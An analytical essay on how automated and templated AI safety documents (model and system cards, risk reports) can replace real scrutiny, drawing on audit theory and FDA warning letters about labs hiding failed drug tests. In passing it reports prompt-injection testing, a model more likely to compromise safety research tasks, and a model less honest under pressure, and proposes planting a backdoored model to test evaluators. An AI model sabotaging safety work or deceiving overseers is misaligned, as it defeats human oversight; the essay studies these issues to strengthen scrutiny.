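# When automated AI safety documentation replaces scrutiny

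## What safety documents are and when they count as evidence

Safety documentation is any written record offered as evidence that a product or system is safe enough to use. Drug makers keep such records for every batch, and companies that run hazardous plants file them with regulators. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish them too, usually on the day they release a new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot). Few outsiders can examine the test data, so regulators, journalists and hospitals buying software mostly have to rely on what the developer wrote.

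Developers write less and less of this text from scratch. They reuse fixed headings and stock sentences, let software fill in the numbers, and have language models (AI systems that generate text) draft or review passages. This saves effort and can make documents more consistent, but it also lets a company produce a thorough-looking safety document with very little checking. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a safety claim is true. *Scrutiny* is examination by someone able and willing to find that the claim is false. A safety document can report the results of scrutiny or take its place, and readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

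### The main kinds of document

Modern practice in AI starts with the model card, a structured document on one model's uses, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page card. It would have nine sections, from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. They were mainly worried about uneven performance. Commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the documentation released with models included very little about such failures. The developer writes the card for readers ranging from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions.

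A system card is a longer report, issued with an AI release, on the developer's safety tests and their results. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, says that a model card covers how to understand and use a model, while a system card covers how the developer assessed, constrained and released a whole system, including its filters and usage rules. These documents have grown much longer. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, counted one page for OpenAI's GPT-3 card in 2020 and about 60 for its GPT-5 card in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long. Customers, policymakers, safety researchers and journalists all read the same text for different purposes. The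 developer's own staff ran most of the tests it describes.

The labels are loose, though. Google DeepMind calls its release documents model cards even when they include findings on dangerous capabilities.

An evaluation report is narrower. It describes one test or set of tests and is written by the developer or an outside tester, mainly for specialists. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists the context such a report needs: who the evaluators were, what they covered and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result.

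A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months that covers all its public models. Internal experts draft it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve it. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, then receive it along with the internal feedback, while the public gets a redacted version. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the trust to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

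In most of these cases, the company that wants to release the product writes the document, and the people there who contribute to it have different aims. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, describe engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who focus on risk and communications staff who manage the message. Documentation also matters commercially. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

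### Three degrees of automation

The mildest form of automation is the fixed template. In a *templated document*, someone chooses the headings, and often the wording, before anyone knows the facts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) is a model card of this kind. For all or part of nine entries, including training data, safety policies and the approach to safety evaluation, it refers to the previous model's card. That card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from the month before, refers to the card for the model before that for the same nine entries. This is reasonable where nothing has changed, but templates also preserve outdated text. A footnote to the safety table in the 3.7 card names Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison model, but the table compares 3.7 with 3.6.

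At the next level of automation, software fills the fields from a database. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pulls test results, settings and model details from existing collections and assembles them into standard records, covering 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. This avoids errors from retyping scores, but the system can still attach a correct score to the wrong model, because the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources.

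At the third degree, a language model drafts the text. The same system does this for its descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests). They come from a tool in which a language model writes a card from catalogues, code repositories and papers, and a further step then checks the facts for consistency. Researchers have begun to measure how accurate such drafts are. Even if the drafts are mostly accurate, readers lose the blanks that a database leaves where it has no data, because a language model can write a fluent sentence without any.

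Templates are still useful. When Mamirov and colleagues examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face, they found 947 different section names. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 labels. Anyone comparing ten models would have to look for the same fact in ten places. A fixed list of headings solves that and also makes gaps visible, since an empty box is much easier to notice than a subject missing from an essay.

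Templates can also make authors address awkward subjects that few would raise unprompted. Mitchell and colleagues included a prompt for uses that a model is not fit for, which they based on warning labels for food and toys. Anthropic requires each of its risk reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safety practices in the previous report, as well as any missed goals on its safety roadmap. But a template covers only what its designers thought of, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that their own list was incomplete.

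### From raw record to safety claim

However much is automated, a safety document comes at the end of a chain. The chain starts with the *raw record*, the original data behind a summary, such as an instrument file in a laboratory. For an AI test, it is the full log of a run: the prompts, the model's answers, the scores and the configuration. *Metadata* is data about a record, such as who made it, when, and with what settings. An *audit trail* is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. Someone summarizes the raw records, perhaps as a percentage or a chart, and someone then draws a safety claim from the summary.

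An audit trail shows changes to the underlying test records, whether or not anyone wished to mention them. A published list of corrections shows less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a list, dated two days after release, that corrects the model name on three figures and a setting for one test. The list is useful to readers, but it covers only the published text and only what the company chose to log.

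Information can go missing before anyone starts writing, because tests cover only some situations. Anthropic notes, for example, that its automated behavioral audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of settings with several AI agents. Labels on test runs can also be wrong. The security firm Gray Swan tests Claude models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. A default setting had changed, and the test code had not set the option explicitly. Readers of the published tables had no way to notice the error.

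Summarizing a record loses more information, even when every number is right. In one of the coding tests in the Fable 5.1 card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in only 9.26% of attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A safety filter had diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, and no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anthropic printed all three results, but a shorter document would have had room for only one, and readers' impression of the test would have depended on which one it was.

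In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarized a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks by saying that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, another of its models. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether the number of flags was large or small.

Selection is harder to spot than compression because readers cannot see what a document leaves out. Anthropic tried an unusual remedy for the Fable 5.1 card by giving a different model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asking whether a near-final draft of the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) was a fair account of them. The published reply called the draft accurate but noted that two further observations from outside partners appeared only in aggregate, and that the list of blind spots omitted some that staff knew about. Anthropic answered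 that it needed the partners' approval to describe the two observations, and that it considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. The review has some value because Mythos 5 had access to material that ordinary readers do not, but it falls short of independent scrutiny because the company used its own model and wrote the prompt.

The next step is to draw claims from the summary. Khuu and colleagues went through the GPT-5 system card by hand and traced 74 claims to 22 safety requirements, none of which the card explicitly stated as requirements. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned a single requirement, about biological and chemical capabilities, while the requirement that the model be fair rested on one claim. Sometimes the evidence comes from a different system. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.6 Flash unlikely to reach any critical capability level mainly because an earlier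 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had not, though it did run extra cybersecurity tests on the new one. That inference may well be sound, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would take it for a test result.

Outside readers have objected to this step in particular. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator that had seen some non-public material, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card disclosed safety regressions but placed them beneath a reassuring headline. The regressions included a test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research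 tasks.

Many readers get the claim even less directly, through a summary. Anthropic publishes web summaries of its system cards, and Google DeepMind puts full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards.

### Would the document read differently if the system were unsafe?

A clean report is evidence of safety only if it would read differently were the system unsafe. If the company would have published much the same text either way, the text gives readers no reason to change their minds, even if every sentence is accurate. This test applies only to safety claims. A list of intended uses or a licence can be useful without passing it.

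Probability theory has an exact version, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of a clean report if the system is unsafe) ÷ (chance of a clean report if the system is safe)

The reader updates by multiplying the odds of danger they held before reading the report by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more a clean report should reassure them.

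Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a system has a 10% prior chance of being unsafe and that a safe system gets a clean report 95% of the time. If checking is weak, an unsafe system might get a clean report 90% of the time. An unsafe system is then about 0.95 times as likely as a safe one to get a clean report (0.90 ÷ 0.95), so a clean report lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 10% to about 9.5%. If closer scrutiny cuts the 90% to 30%, the ratio drops to about 0.32, and the chance that a system with a clean report is unsafe falls to about 3.4%. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 of them unsafe, 855 safe systems would get clean reports, along with 90 unsafe ones under weak checking or 30 under closer scrutiny.

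| Out of 1,000 systems | Weak checking | Real scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems with a clean report | 90 | 30 |
| Safe systems with a clean report | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of danger after a clean report | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Chance of danger after a critical report | 18% | 61% |

The bottom row shows that under weak checking, even a critical report is weak evidence of danger, because most such reports concern safe systems. Tougher checkers will probably also raise more false alarms, but a clean report from them would still be useful evidence. Even if safe systems got a clean report only 80% of the time, a clean report after real scrutiny would lower the chance of danger to 4%.

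An unsafe system can get a clean report in two ways: the tests miss the danger, or they reveal it and the report's writers leave it out or play it down. A better template may help with omissions and understatement, but it does very little about dangers the tests miss.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real AI developer, but readers can look for signs of them. In both the July and the August Gemini cards, Google DeepMind wrote that manual review had confirmed that "losses were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". On the main automated test of text safety, the July model scored better than its predecessor, while the August model scored 1.17 percentage points worse. The quoted statement could be true both times, since the July model scored worse than its predecessor on other measures. But because the wording was the same in both cards, readers can learn almost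 nothing from it about whether the results improved or worsened. Any evidence is in the table, where the figures did change.

Some safety documents do report worse assessments when the evidence worsens. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and reported that the new model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, initially skeptical of such reports, came to view them favorably after reading the August 2026 one because it contained information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. That view was conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst information. Admitting moderate faults is good evidence only if the author would also have admitted a grave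 one, which is very hard to judge without access to the raw records.

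## Theory: how checking can become a ritual

Readers who cannot see the raw records usually trust that someone else, such as an auditor, regulator or review board, has checked them. Since the 1970s, sociologists and accounting scholars have argued that such checks can become rituals, in which people carry out every step and feel reassured by the result even though the steps had little chance of finding a problem. Their theories don't depend on anyone lying, and differ mainly in how they explain the survival of checks that find nothing. None of the theories covers machine-written safety documents, so the predictions about automation below are extrapolations.

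### Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of the argument in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, and a 1997 book, *The Audit Society*. He had noticed that audits were spreading in Britain from company accounts to medicine, the environment, data and many other areas. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) is a hostile reading of a 1994 chapter in which Power condensed the argument, but it quotes enough of the chapter to make the steps easy to follow.

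The argument begins with a demand for accountability. Shareholders own a company but cannot watch its managers all day, so an outside auditor vouches for the accounts. According to Power, British governments later extended this arrangement to public services. They wanted public bodies to manage themselves but also wanted to keep central control, and audit seemed to allow both.

An auditor can examine only what leaves a record, so managers who expect an audit create forms, procedures and jobs that produce records. These make the organization auditable, but not necessarily accountable. A university department, for example, could keep a perfect file on its teaching while its students learned very little.

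A large organization does too much for auditors to re-examine it all, so they check its system for monitoring itself. For example, if a store keeps vaccines cold, an inspector could put a thermometer in the fridge. A systems auditor would ask whether the store has a written temperature procedure, whether staff sign the log twice a day and whether a manager reviews it. This is often sensible, because if the controls work, the log covers every day of the year rather than just the afternoon of an inspection. But if staff fill in the whole week's log from memory every Friday, the auditor will find a complete log even if the vaccines have been warm since Tuesday.

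Power argued that audits ultimately produce comfort. The public expects auditors to catch fraud and looming collapse, while auditors promise much less. Power thought this gap suited both auditors, who could charge fees that matched the high expectations, and regulators, who could point to a high level of apparent assurance. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an audit succeeded, so failures do little to discredit auditing, and an anxious public asks for more of it.

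Automated writing would make several of these steps easier. Software that fills in fields can produce an auditable record of almost any activity with very little effort. An auditor who faces thousands of such records will probably examine the software, checking whether it draws on the right database and whether someone approved the template. That would catch copying errors, but it would not have caught the mislabelled test runs that Gray Swan found behind Anthropic's earlier system cards, because the fault lay in the test settings and every later step could have worked perfectly.

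The effect on comfort is harder to predict. If comfort comes merely from the fact that a check took place, as Power held, readers should still feel it when an AI wrote the document. But they may learn that a long report now takes minutes to produce, and trust such reports less.

### Decoupling

An older idea from the sociology of organizations lies behind Power's argument. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organizations have so many departments, policies and official programs. Researchers who studied organizations closely kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran evaluations too vague to control anything. These findings cast doubt on the usual answer, that such structures coordinate work efficiently.

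Meyer and Rowan proposed that the structures also bring legitimacy. An organization with procedures that society considers proper looks modern and responsible. This helps it attract money and defend itself against charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Legitimacy matters most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can rule it defective, but it is much harder to show that a high school educated a graduate badly. Schools therefore depend more than carmakers on following accepted procedures.

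Accepted procedures are general and may not fit the work at hand. An official curriculum, for example, may not suit the students in the room. A school that strictly enforced its procedures and measured the results would mostly publicize its own failures. So organizations let their formal procedures diverge from what their people do, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. Managers leave the work to professionals and keep the goals vague. Data on results become scarce, and hospitals, for instance, try to ignore their cure rates. Inspections continue, but they are largely ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this and take credentials at face value, because a close inspection would imply that someone was not acting in good faith.

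Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to a procedure often work hard out of public view to get good results. The two sociologists took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse overall.

AI safety is more like a school's teaching than a car because customers have trouble judging it. They can find out whether a model writes working code, but can hardly find out how it behaves in one conversation in a million. On this theory, developers will feel strong pressure to have the proper documents whether or not the testing behind them is good. Automation reduces the work of producing documents much more than the work of careful testing, so the gap between the two should widen. Meyer and Rowan also observed that organizations in the same industry look alike on paper but vary a great deal in practice. If developers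 share templates and draft with the same few language models, their documents should become even more alike, and readers will find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. This could change if outsiders gain better ways to measure a model's safety, which would make it harder for developers to rely on paperwork.

Later scholars noticed a different gap. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, takes from the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell the idea of *means–ends decoupling*, in which staff follow a procedure faithfully but it no longer serves its purpose. In the vaccine store, staff might read the thermometer twice a day as required, but it hangs beside the cooling unit, where the air is always cold. Comparing the store's reports with its raw records could expose invented temperatures but not the badly placed thermometer, because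 its readings are genuine. Bromley and Powell think this problem is growing, especially where goals are imprecise, as with diversity or environmental sustainability. Safety is arguably another such goal.

### Why staff keep producing records they distrust

Legitimacy and regulation explain why an organization starts keeping records, but not why staff who think the records are crude go on producing them and even extend them to new areas. Power tries to explain this in a 2019 article.

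Its central idea is the audit trail, a term Power uses for the whole path from a piece of work to the published account of it, not just an automatic log of changes to a file. Somebody first turns an action into a "primary trace", a simplified and standardized record such as a tick on a checklist or an answer on a questionnaire. Others then combine the traces into reports, metrics and rankings. The simplification is necessary because nobody can combine records that all take different forms, but it leaves out much of what the people doing the work care about.

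These people feel two opposing forces, which Power calls push and pull. Push is their resistance to having their work reduced to a form. Pull is the attraction of the result: figures make a confusing job simpler, allow comparisons and bring recognition. Academics who consider citation counts a poor measure still enjoy being cited. As people repeat the routine, pull grows and push fades, and Power divides the change into three stages:

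1. Staff comply because they must. Recording is irregular, and they openly criticize it.
2. Recording becomes routine. Staff now argue about how to improve the records, since rejecting them outright is tiring and may put their jobs at risk.
3. Staff treat the records as plain facts about performance. They produce them without pressure from regulators and carry the method into new areas.

The records acquire what Power calls "facticity", meaning that people experience them as facts. Facticity has little to do with accuracy, and even false numbers can have it.

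A partly invented story shows the stages. A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her published work helped him to change his company's management. She is pleased, but thinks no more of it. Then her university has to report on the outside impact of its research, and her dean presses her to build a case study around the email. She considers the exercise crude, but the case study gets the top score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues begin to ask her for advice. Eventually she seeks out such emails, edits them, and files them in case of an inspection. She never lies, and her research has not changed.

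The speed of this change depends on the setting. People who fear blame put up little resistance and over-document from the start. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies show that their internal controls worked, and companies documented those controls far beyond what the law required. Influential specialist departments also speed up the change. A risk manager whom the board listens to can spread a new kind of record quickly, while a diversity officer who runs one half-day training session a year may collect only attendance certificates.

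Resistance is also weaker where doing the work produces the record. Before takeoff, pilots tick off items on a checklist, and each tick is both part of checking the aircraft and a record that an auditor can read later. Pilots normally design these lists themselves. A university that must prove its impact, or a bank that must prove its good culture, has no such routine. Power expects more box-ticking there, with staff producing the record without doing what it is supposed to document.

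The pilots' example suggests that the reliability of a document depends heavily on which step is automated. A test program that writes a log as it runs resembles the pilot's tick, because running the test also produces the record. A paragraph that a language model writes about the run a week later is not tied to it in this way. Companies that automate the logging should therefore get more reliable documents than those that automate only the prose.

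Automated drafting may also remove useful complaints. In the first stage, the people who complain that a form misses the point are those who have to fit their work into it. If a language model fills in the form, engineers may never read the result closely enough to object. Fear of blame should also make documents longer, now that extra pages take almost no effort to write. AI release documents have grown much longer, but that is weak support for the theory because developers also run far more tests than they did in 2020.

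The model may also not hold here. It relies on people changing their minds as they repeat a task. If software does the repeating, they may never become attached to the records, and might regard machine-written reports as filler. Power left the effect of digital technology open in 2019. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) returned to the subject and called for research on how the thesis needs adjusting as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur.

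### Fantasy documents and probative blindness

Researchers who study accidents and disasters have reached similar ideas. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills at sea, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and recovering from nuclear war. The planners had almost no relevant experience, because nobody had ever done these things successfully. Clarke called such plans *fantasy documents*. They make an event that nobody knows how to control look like an ordinary management problem, which helps an organization persuade regulators and the public to trust it with a dangerous technology. Planners often liken the unknown event to a familiar one, and they may sincerely believe the comparison. For example, they may treat flight from a radiation leak as much like any other evacuation.

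Detail makes such a plan persuasive, and it used to take work. Someone had to decide how many buses an evacuation needed, and might have noticed along the way that there were too few drivers. A language model can write the bus timetable without anyone doing that work. If Clarke is right, machine drafting will do the most damage in passages about what an organization understands least, such as its plan for a kind of AI failure that has never happened. Descriptions of routine benchmarks should suffer less, because the drafter can copy real results and readers can check them.

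Comparison with a familiar case is not always fantasy. Google DeepMind's inference from an older Gemini model to a newer one has the same form as the nuclear war planners' reasoning, but the company had tested the older model, while the planners had no tested case to compare with.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, identified a more general problem, in which a safety activity raises confidence but can't reveal faults. "Probative" is a legal term describing evidence that helps to prove something. They found this blindness by looking back at accidents, and also in everyday safety work. It can arise from the way people set up an analysis, as when those who prepared the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A conscientious engineer working alone could fall into it, even with no public to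 reassure or regulator to satisfy. Rae and Alexander wanted a description that people could use to examine current safety activities without waiting for an accident.

A check that is good at finding one problem can miss another. The consistency check that Reuel and colleagues apply to machine-written benchmark descriptions may well catch an invented figure, but it cannot reveal that a benchmark measures the wrong thing if every source describes it in the same way.

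Automation favors checks that software can do easily, such as whether every section is present, whether the figures match the database, and whether the wording follows company policy. If readers respond to the number of completed checks a document lists, each addition will raise their confidence without improving the chance of discovering a danger that nobody tested for.

### Is there an audit society?

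Maltby denies that there is an audit explosion, partly because Power never defined "audit" and treated very different practices as a single idea. An explosion is easy to find if everything called an audit counts as evidence. Maltby mocks this with the examples of a gym that sells an "audit" of customers' muscles and a Scottish school project in which children audit their own snacks and lunches.

The history of audit is also longer and more varied than Power allowed. Power presented company audit as the model that the public sector later copied, but officials of the English Exchequer were already auditing in the 1170s. Auditors have also worked for different groups. In the cotton companies of Oldham in the mid-nineteenth century, small shareholders acted as amateur auditors, and local newspapers published the accounts. By the end of the century, large investors had bought out the small ones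 and changed the voting rules. They preferred financial controls and inside knowledge to audit. This suggests that the value of an audit depends heavily on who appoints the auditor and who needs the findings, which tends to get lost in Power's sweeping account.

Maltby cites a more damaging objection, from a 2004 study of public-sector management in eight countries by the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues. They found that the role of audit had declined, and they called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that Power had picked cases because they showed the outcome that the theory was meant to explain. Someone who studies only failed audits will find plenty of checklists and signatures, but successful audits may contain just as many. The objection is stronger because Power wrote in 2003 that the empirical challenge was to gather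 evidence of negative consequences.

Maltby also thinks Power forgot the people who would benefit from audits that work, such as employees and creditors who could cut their losses if warned in time. Failures can have very public consequences, as when the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it failed to detect the fraud at Enron. Audits sometimes give unwelcome results even to the company that paid for them. Maltby's example is a 1997 audit by Ernst & Young that reported lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam.

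Maltby makes the harshest charge, that the whole literature expresses the anger of senior professionals at having to account for themselves. This is probably partly true. But people who dislike a form for selfish reasons may still be right that it measures nothing, and they are often the first to know.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had raised: the focus on the UK, the selection of cases and the lack of a mechanism. Power offers the audit-trail model as an answer. The model does supply a mechanism, but this shows only how a ritual could persist, not how often one does. The 2019 article is purely theoretical and presents its propositions as testable hypotheses without testing them. They would also be hard to refute, because Power expects staff to embrace their records whether or not the records are good. Power does concede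 in the article that people are unlikely to lose their critical judgment altogether.

These objections still allow the narrower claim that a particular check can comfort people without being able to find faults. This can be true of only some audits, whatever the country or decade, and researchers can test it one check at a time. A trial of pollution auditors did so by changing how some of them got work and were paid.

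Power also came to see more good in crude records than the early work had suggested. A value such as fairness has little effect on an organization until somebody turns it into a routine. The cost of patient care was just an idea that health economists promoted until accounting made it a fact inside hospitals. Companies at first treated Sarbanes-Oxley as a box-ticking exercise, but over time it let the public see and discuss internal controls. The same could happen with model cards. A required figure for error rates on darker-skinned women's faces is a crude summary of fairness, but once it exists, somebody can ask why it got worse. Software that fills in such a figure for thousands of models would spread the benefit with little effort. But people may maintain the figure and forget what it was for, which is why Power describes values that have been turned into routines as always "at risk".

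### Telling a ritual from a working check

Much of what people notice about a check does not show whether it works. Good audits use templates and signatures as much as bad ones do. Sincerity doesn't show that a check works either, because under all of these theories a check can become a ritual while everyone involved is sincere. A long run of clean reports may mean that the products are sound or that the checker is missing their faults.

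An outsider learns the most about a checker when there is a fault to find. The outsider can wait for a fault to appear, or plant one by giving the checker a file with a known, serious defect among ordinary files, and see what happens.

| Observation | If the check is a ritual | If the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants a serious fault | The report reads much as usual | The report describes the fault |
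| Someone else measures the same thing independently | Reported values stay within the limit whatever the real ones do | Reported and measured values rise and fall together |
| A bad result arrives just before a deadline | Staff reword the result | Staff can delay the release, and sometimes do |
| Staff value the records | Quite possible | Quite possible |

The location of a planted fault determines what it tests. A false entry in the vaccine store's log tests only whether anyone reads the log. To find out whether the thermometer hangs in the wrong place, someone has to warm the fridge and see whether the readings change. An AI developer could do the equivalent by training a model with a hidden dangerous habit and giving it to the testing team without warning. If the team reported no problems, the company would know that its tests could not detect that habit, even if staff had followed the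 procedure faithfully.

Automation makes one version of this experiment much easier. Human auditors grow suspicious after the first planted fault, and they can't write the same report twice from a fresh start. A drafting program has neither limitation. Suppose a company runs one on 100 sets of test records, 50 of which contain a serious failure. If the drafts warn of danger in 47 of the 50 sets with a failure and in 3 of the 50 without one, the wording reflects the test results. If the counts are instead 6 and 5, the program is producing much the same text whatever the tests found. Good counts would be evidence only about the drafting program, since a manager could still soften an accurate draft before the release.

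## Enforcement records: how drug factories' paperwork concealed failed tests

In Power's account, a check can become a ritual without anyone lying. In some drug factories, people did lie or quietly dropped results they disliked, and their paperwork looked much like an honest factory's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories, including foreign ones that sell to the United States, and publishes many of its findings. In a *warning letter*, the agency tells a firm which laws it has broken, often with the dates, the instruments involved and the explanations staff gave. Readers can compare a summary with the raw record behind it, which readers of an AI developer's safety documents can rarely do.

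### From sample to release

Factories make drugs in batches, and US rules called Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) govern how they make, test and document each one. A typical release goes like this:

1. Staff take a sample from the batch. An analyst dissolves a weighed amount and notes the details in a laboratory notebook.
2. The analyst loads vials into numbered positions in an instrument, often one for high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). It pumps the liquid through a packed tube, and the substances in the liquid come out at different times. A detector draws a chart, the *chromatogram*, with a peak for each substance. Gas chromatography does the same with vapor.
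3. The analyst injects a standard solution several times to confirm that the instrument gives consistent readings. This is the *system suitability* test.
4. The analyst injects the sample. Software measures the peaks and works out a figure, such as the percentage of an impurity, and the laboratory compares it with the *specification*, the range that the product must meet.
5. A second person reviews the work, and the laboratory lists the results on a certificate of analysis.
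6. The *quality unit*, the group in the firm that must approve procedures, records and batches, reviews the file and releases or rejects the batch.

One line on the certificate may be based on dozens of electronic files. The software lets an analyst redraw the baseline from which it measures a peak, which can make an impurity look smaller or larger. An analyst may do this honestly, since the automatic baseline is sometimes wrong, but the certificate shows only the final figure.

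### What the FDA expects of a record

The FDA explains its expectations in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document of 18 questions and answers. The agency's inspectors had been finding more and more violations that involved *data integrity*, meaning the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. Good records, according to the FDA, have five properties, which spell ALCOA:

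- **Attributable:** the record shows who did the work.
- **Legible:** people can read it.
- **Contemporaneous:** staff made the record when they did the work.
- **Original:** it is the first record or a true copy.
- **Accurate:** it correctly describes what happened.

These rules make it harder to hide a failed test. Nobody can delete a result anonymously if every action has a name attached. Staff who must record each test as they run it cannot wait for the result before deciding whether to record it.

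The guidance is not binding, though much of it explains regulations that are. Laboratories have to keep all their data, including failures and obvious errors. They may exclude a failed result if an investigation finds a sound scientific reason, but they must still give the quality unit the original result and the report justifying the exclusion. Laboratories also have to keep the metadata. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams.

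The FDA wants firms to keep electronic test files because printouts are often not enough. An infrared spectrometer, for example, identifies a substance by the light it absorbs and produces a file that a reviewer can reprocess. A printout shows only one view of the data, and if it omits part of the spectrum, it may omit a contaminant too. The FDA also wants reviewers to read the audit trail with the rest of the record, much as they would check crossed-out entries on paper. When the quality unit must review data before a batch is released, the audit trail for that data must also be reviewed by then.

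ALCOA does not ensure that a laboratory runs the right test. In July 2026, in *Spa De Soleil, Inc. MARCS-CMS 728508* (2026), the FDA told a California maker of skin products that its validation of a microbiological method was fundamentally flawed. The firm had treated a quantitative test as a pass-or-fail test. Perfect records of such work would meet all five ALCOA conditions and still provide little assurance.

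### Testing until something passes

A simple way to hide a failure is to run the test unofficially first. The FDA described this practice in *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), its April 14 letter to a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. Ava's analysts made "trial injections", supposedly to check that an instrument was ready. But some of the vials contained product samples, so those injections also tested the batch.

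In one case, trial injections of a partly finished topical solution gave results outside the specification. The analyst repeated the test from another vial position and reported the passing result. The laboratory notebook had no record of how the failing samples were prepared, and nobody investigated the failures. In another case, both the trial and the repeat passed, and the analyst reported the better result. Inspectors discovered the practice from chromatograms still on the instruments. An activity log also listed almost two years of injections from the vial position that staff used for trials.

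Ava blamed an operator, who it said had violated company procedure and training by not recording the trials. But under the firm's written procedure for gas chromatography, staff had to make a trial injection and were not to process it as part of the raw data. The FDA considered this particularly concerning because it required staff to break basic rules. Someone who checked only whether analysts had followed the procedure could have approved the omission of a failed test.

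Analysts need to check their instruments before use. They can do this with a standard solution, which gives no indication of whether the batch will pass. The FDA also allows them to use a well-characterized sample from a different batch, under a written procedure.

Other laboratories repeated the official test. *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co. MARCS-CMS 517793*, an FDA letter of April 24, 2017, describes a chromatogram from a Chinese ingredient factory that showed an unknown peak. A different analyst retested the batch five days after the first test, and the peak was absent. The factory used only the second result to decide what to do with the batch. The peak might have come from a dirty instrument or from contamination in the batch, but nobody could tell which without an investigation.

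Laboratories can be selective even when testing the instrument itself. *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd. MARCS-CMS 515080* (2017) describes a case at another Chinese firm, where the written procedure called for six injections of the standard solution. On January 5, 2016, an analyst made seven, and someone permanently deleted the last. Inspectors noticed in the audit trail that it was missing, and the analyst told the FDA's investigator that the laboratory's practice was to make extra injections and delete any undesirable result.

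Repeating a test greatly raises the chance that a bad batch gets through. Suppose a bad batch passes any single test with probability 0.2, and the results are independent of each other. It fails five tests in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. So the chance that it passes at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

| Tests the laboratory is willing to run | Chance that a bad batch passes at least once |
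|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Retesting barely raises a good batch's chance of passing, because it would probably have passed the first time. Suppose that one batch in ten is bad, and that good batches pass a single test 95% of the time and bad ones 20%. If the laboratory tests once, a pass lowers the chance that the batch is bad from 10% to 2.3%. If it tests up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance falls only to 7%. The certificate looks the same either way, but a reader who knew that the batch had failed four times before passing could be more than 99.9% sure that it was bad.

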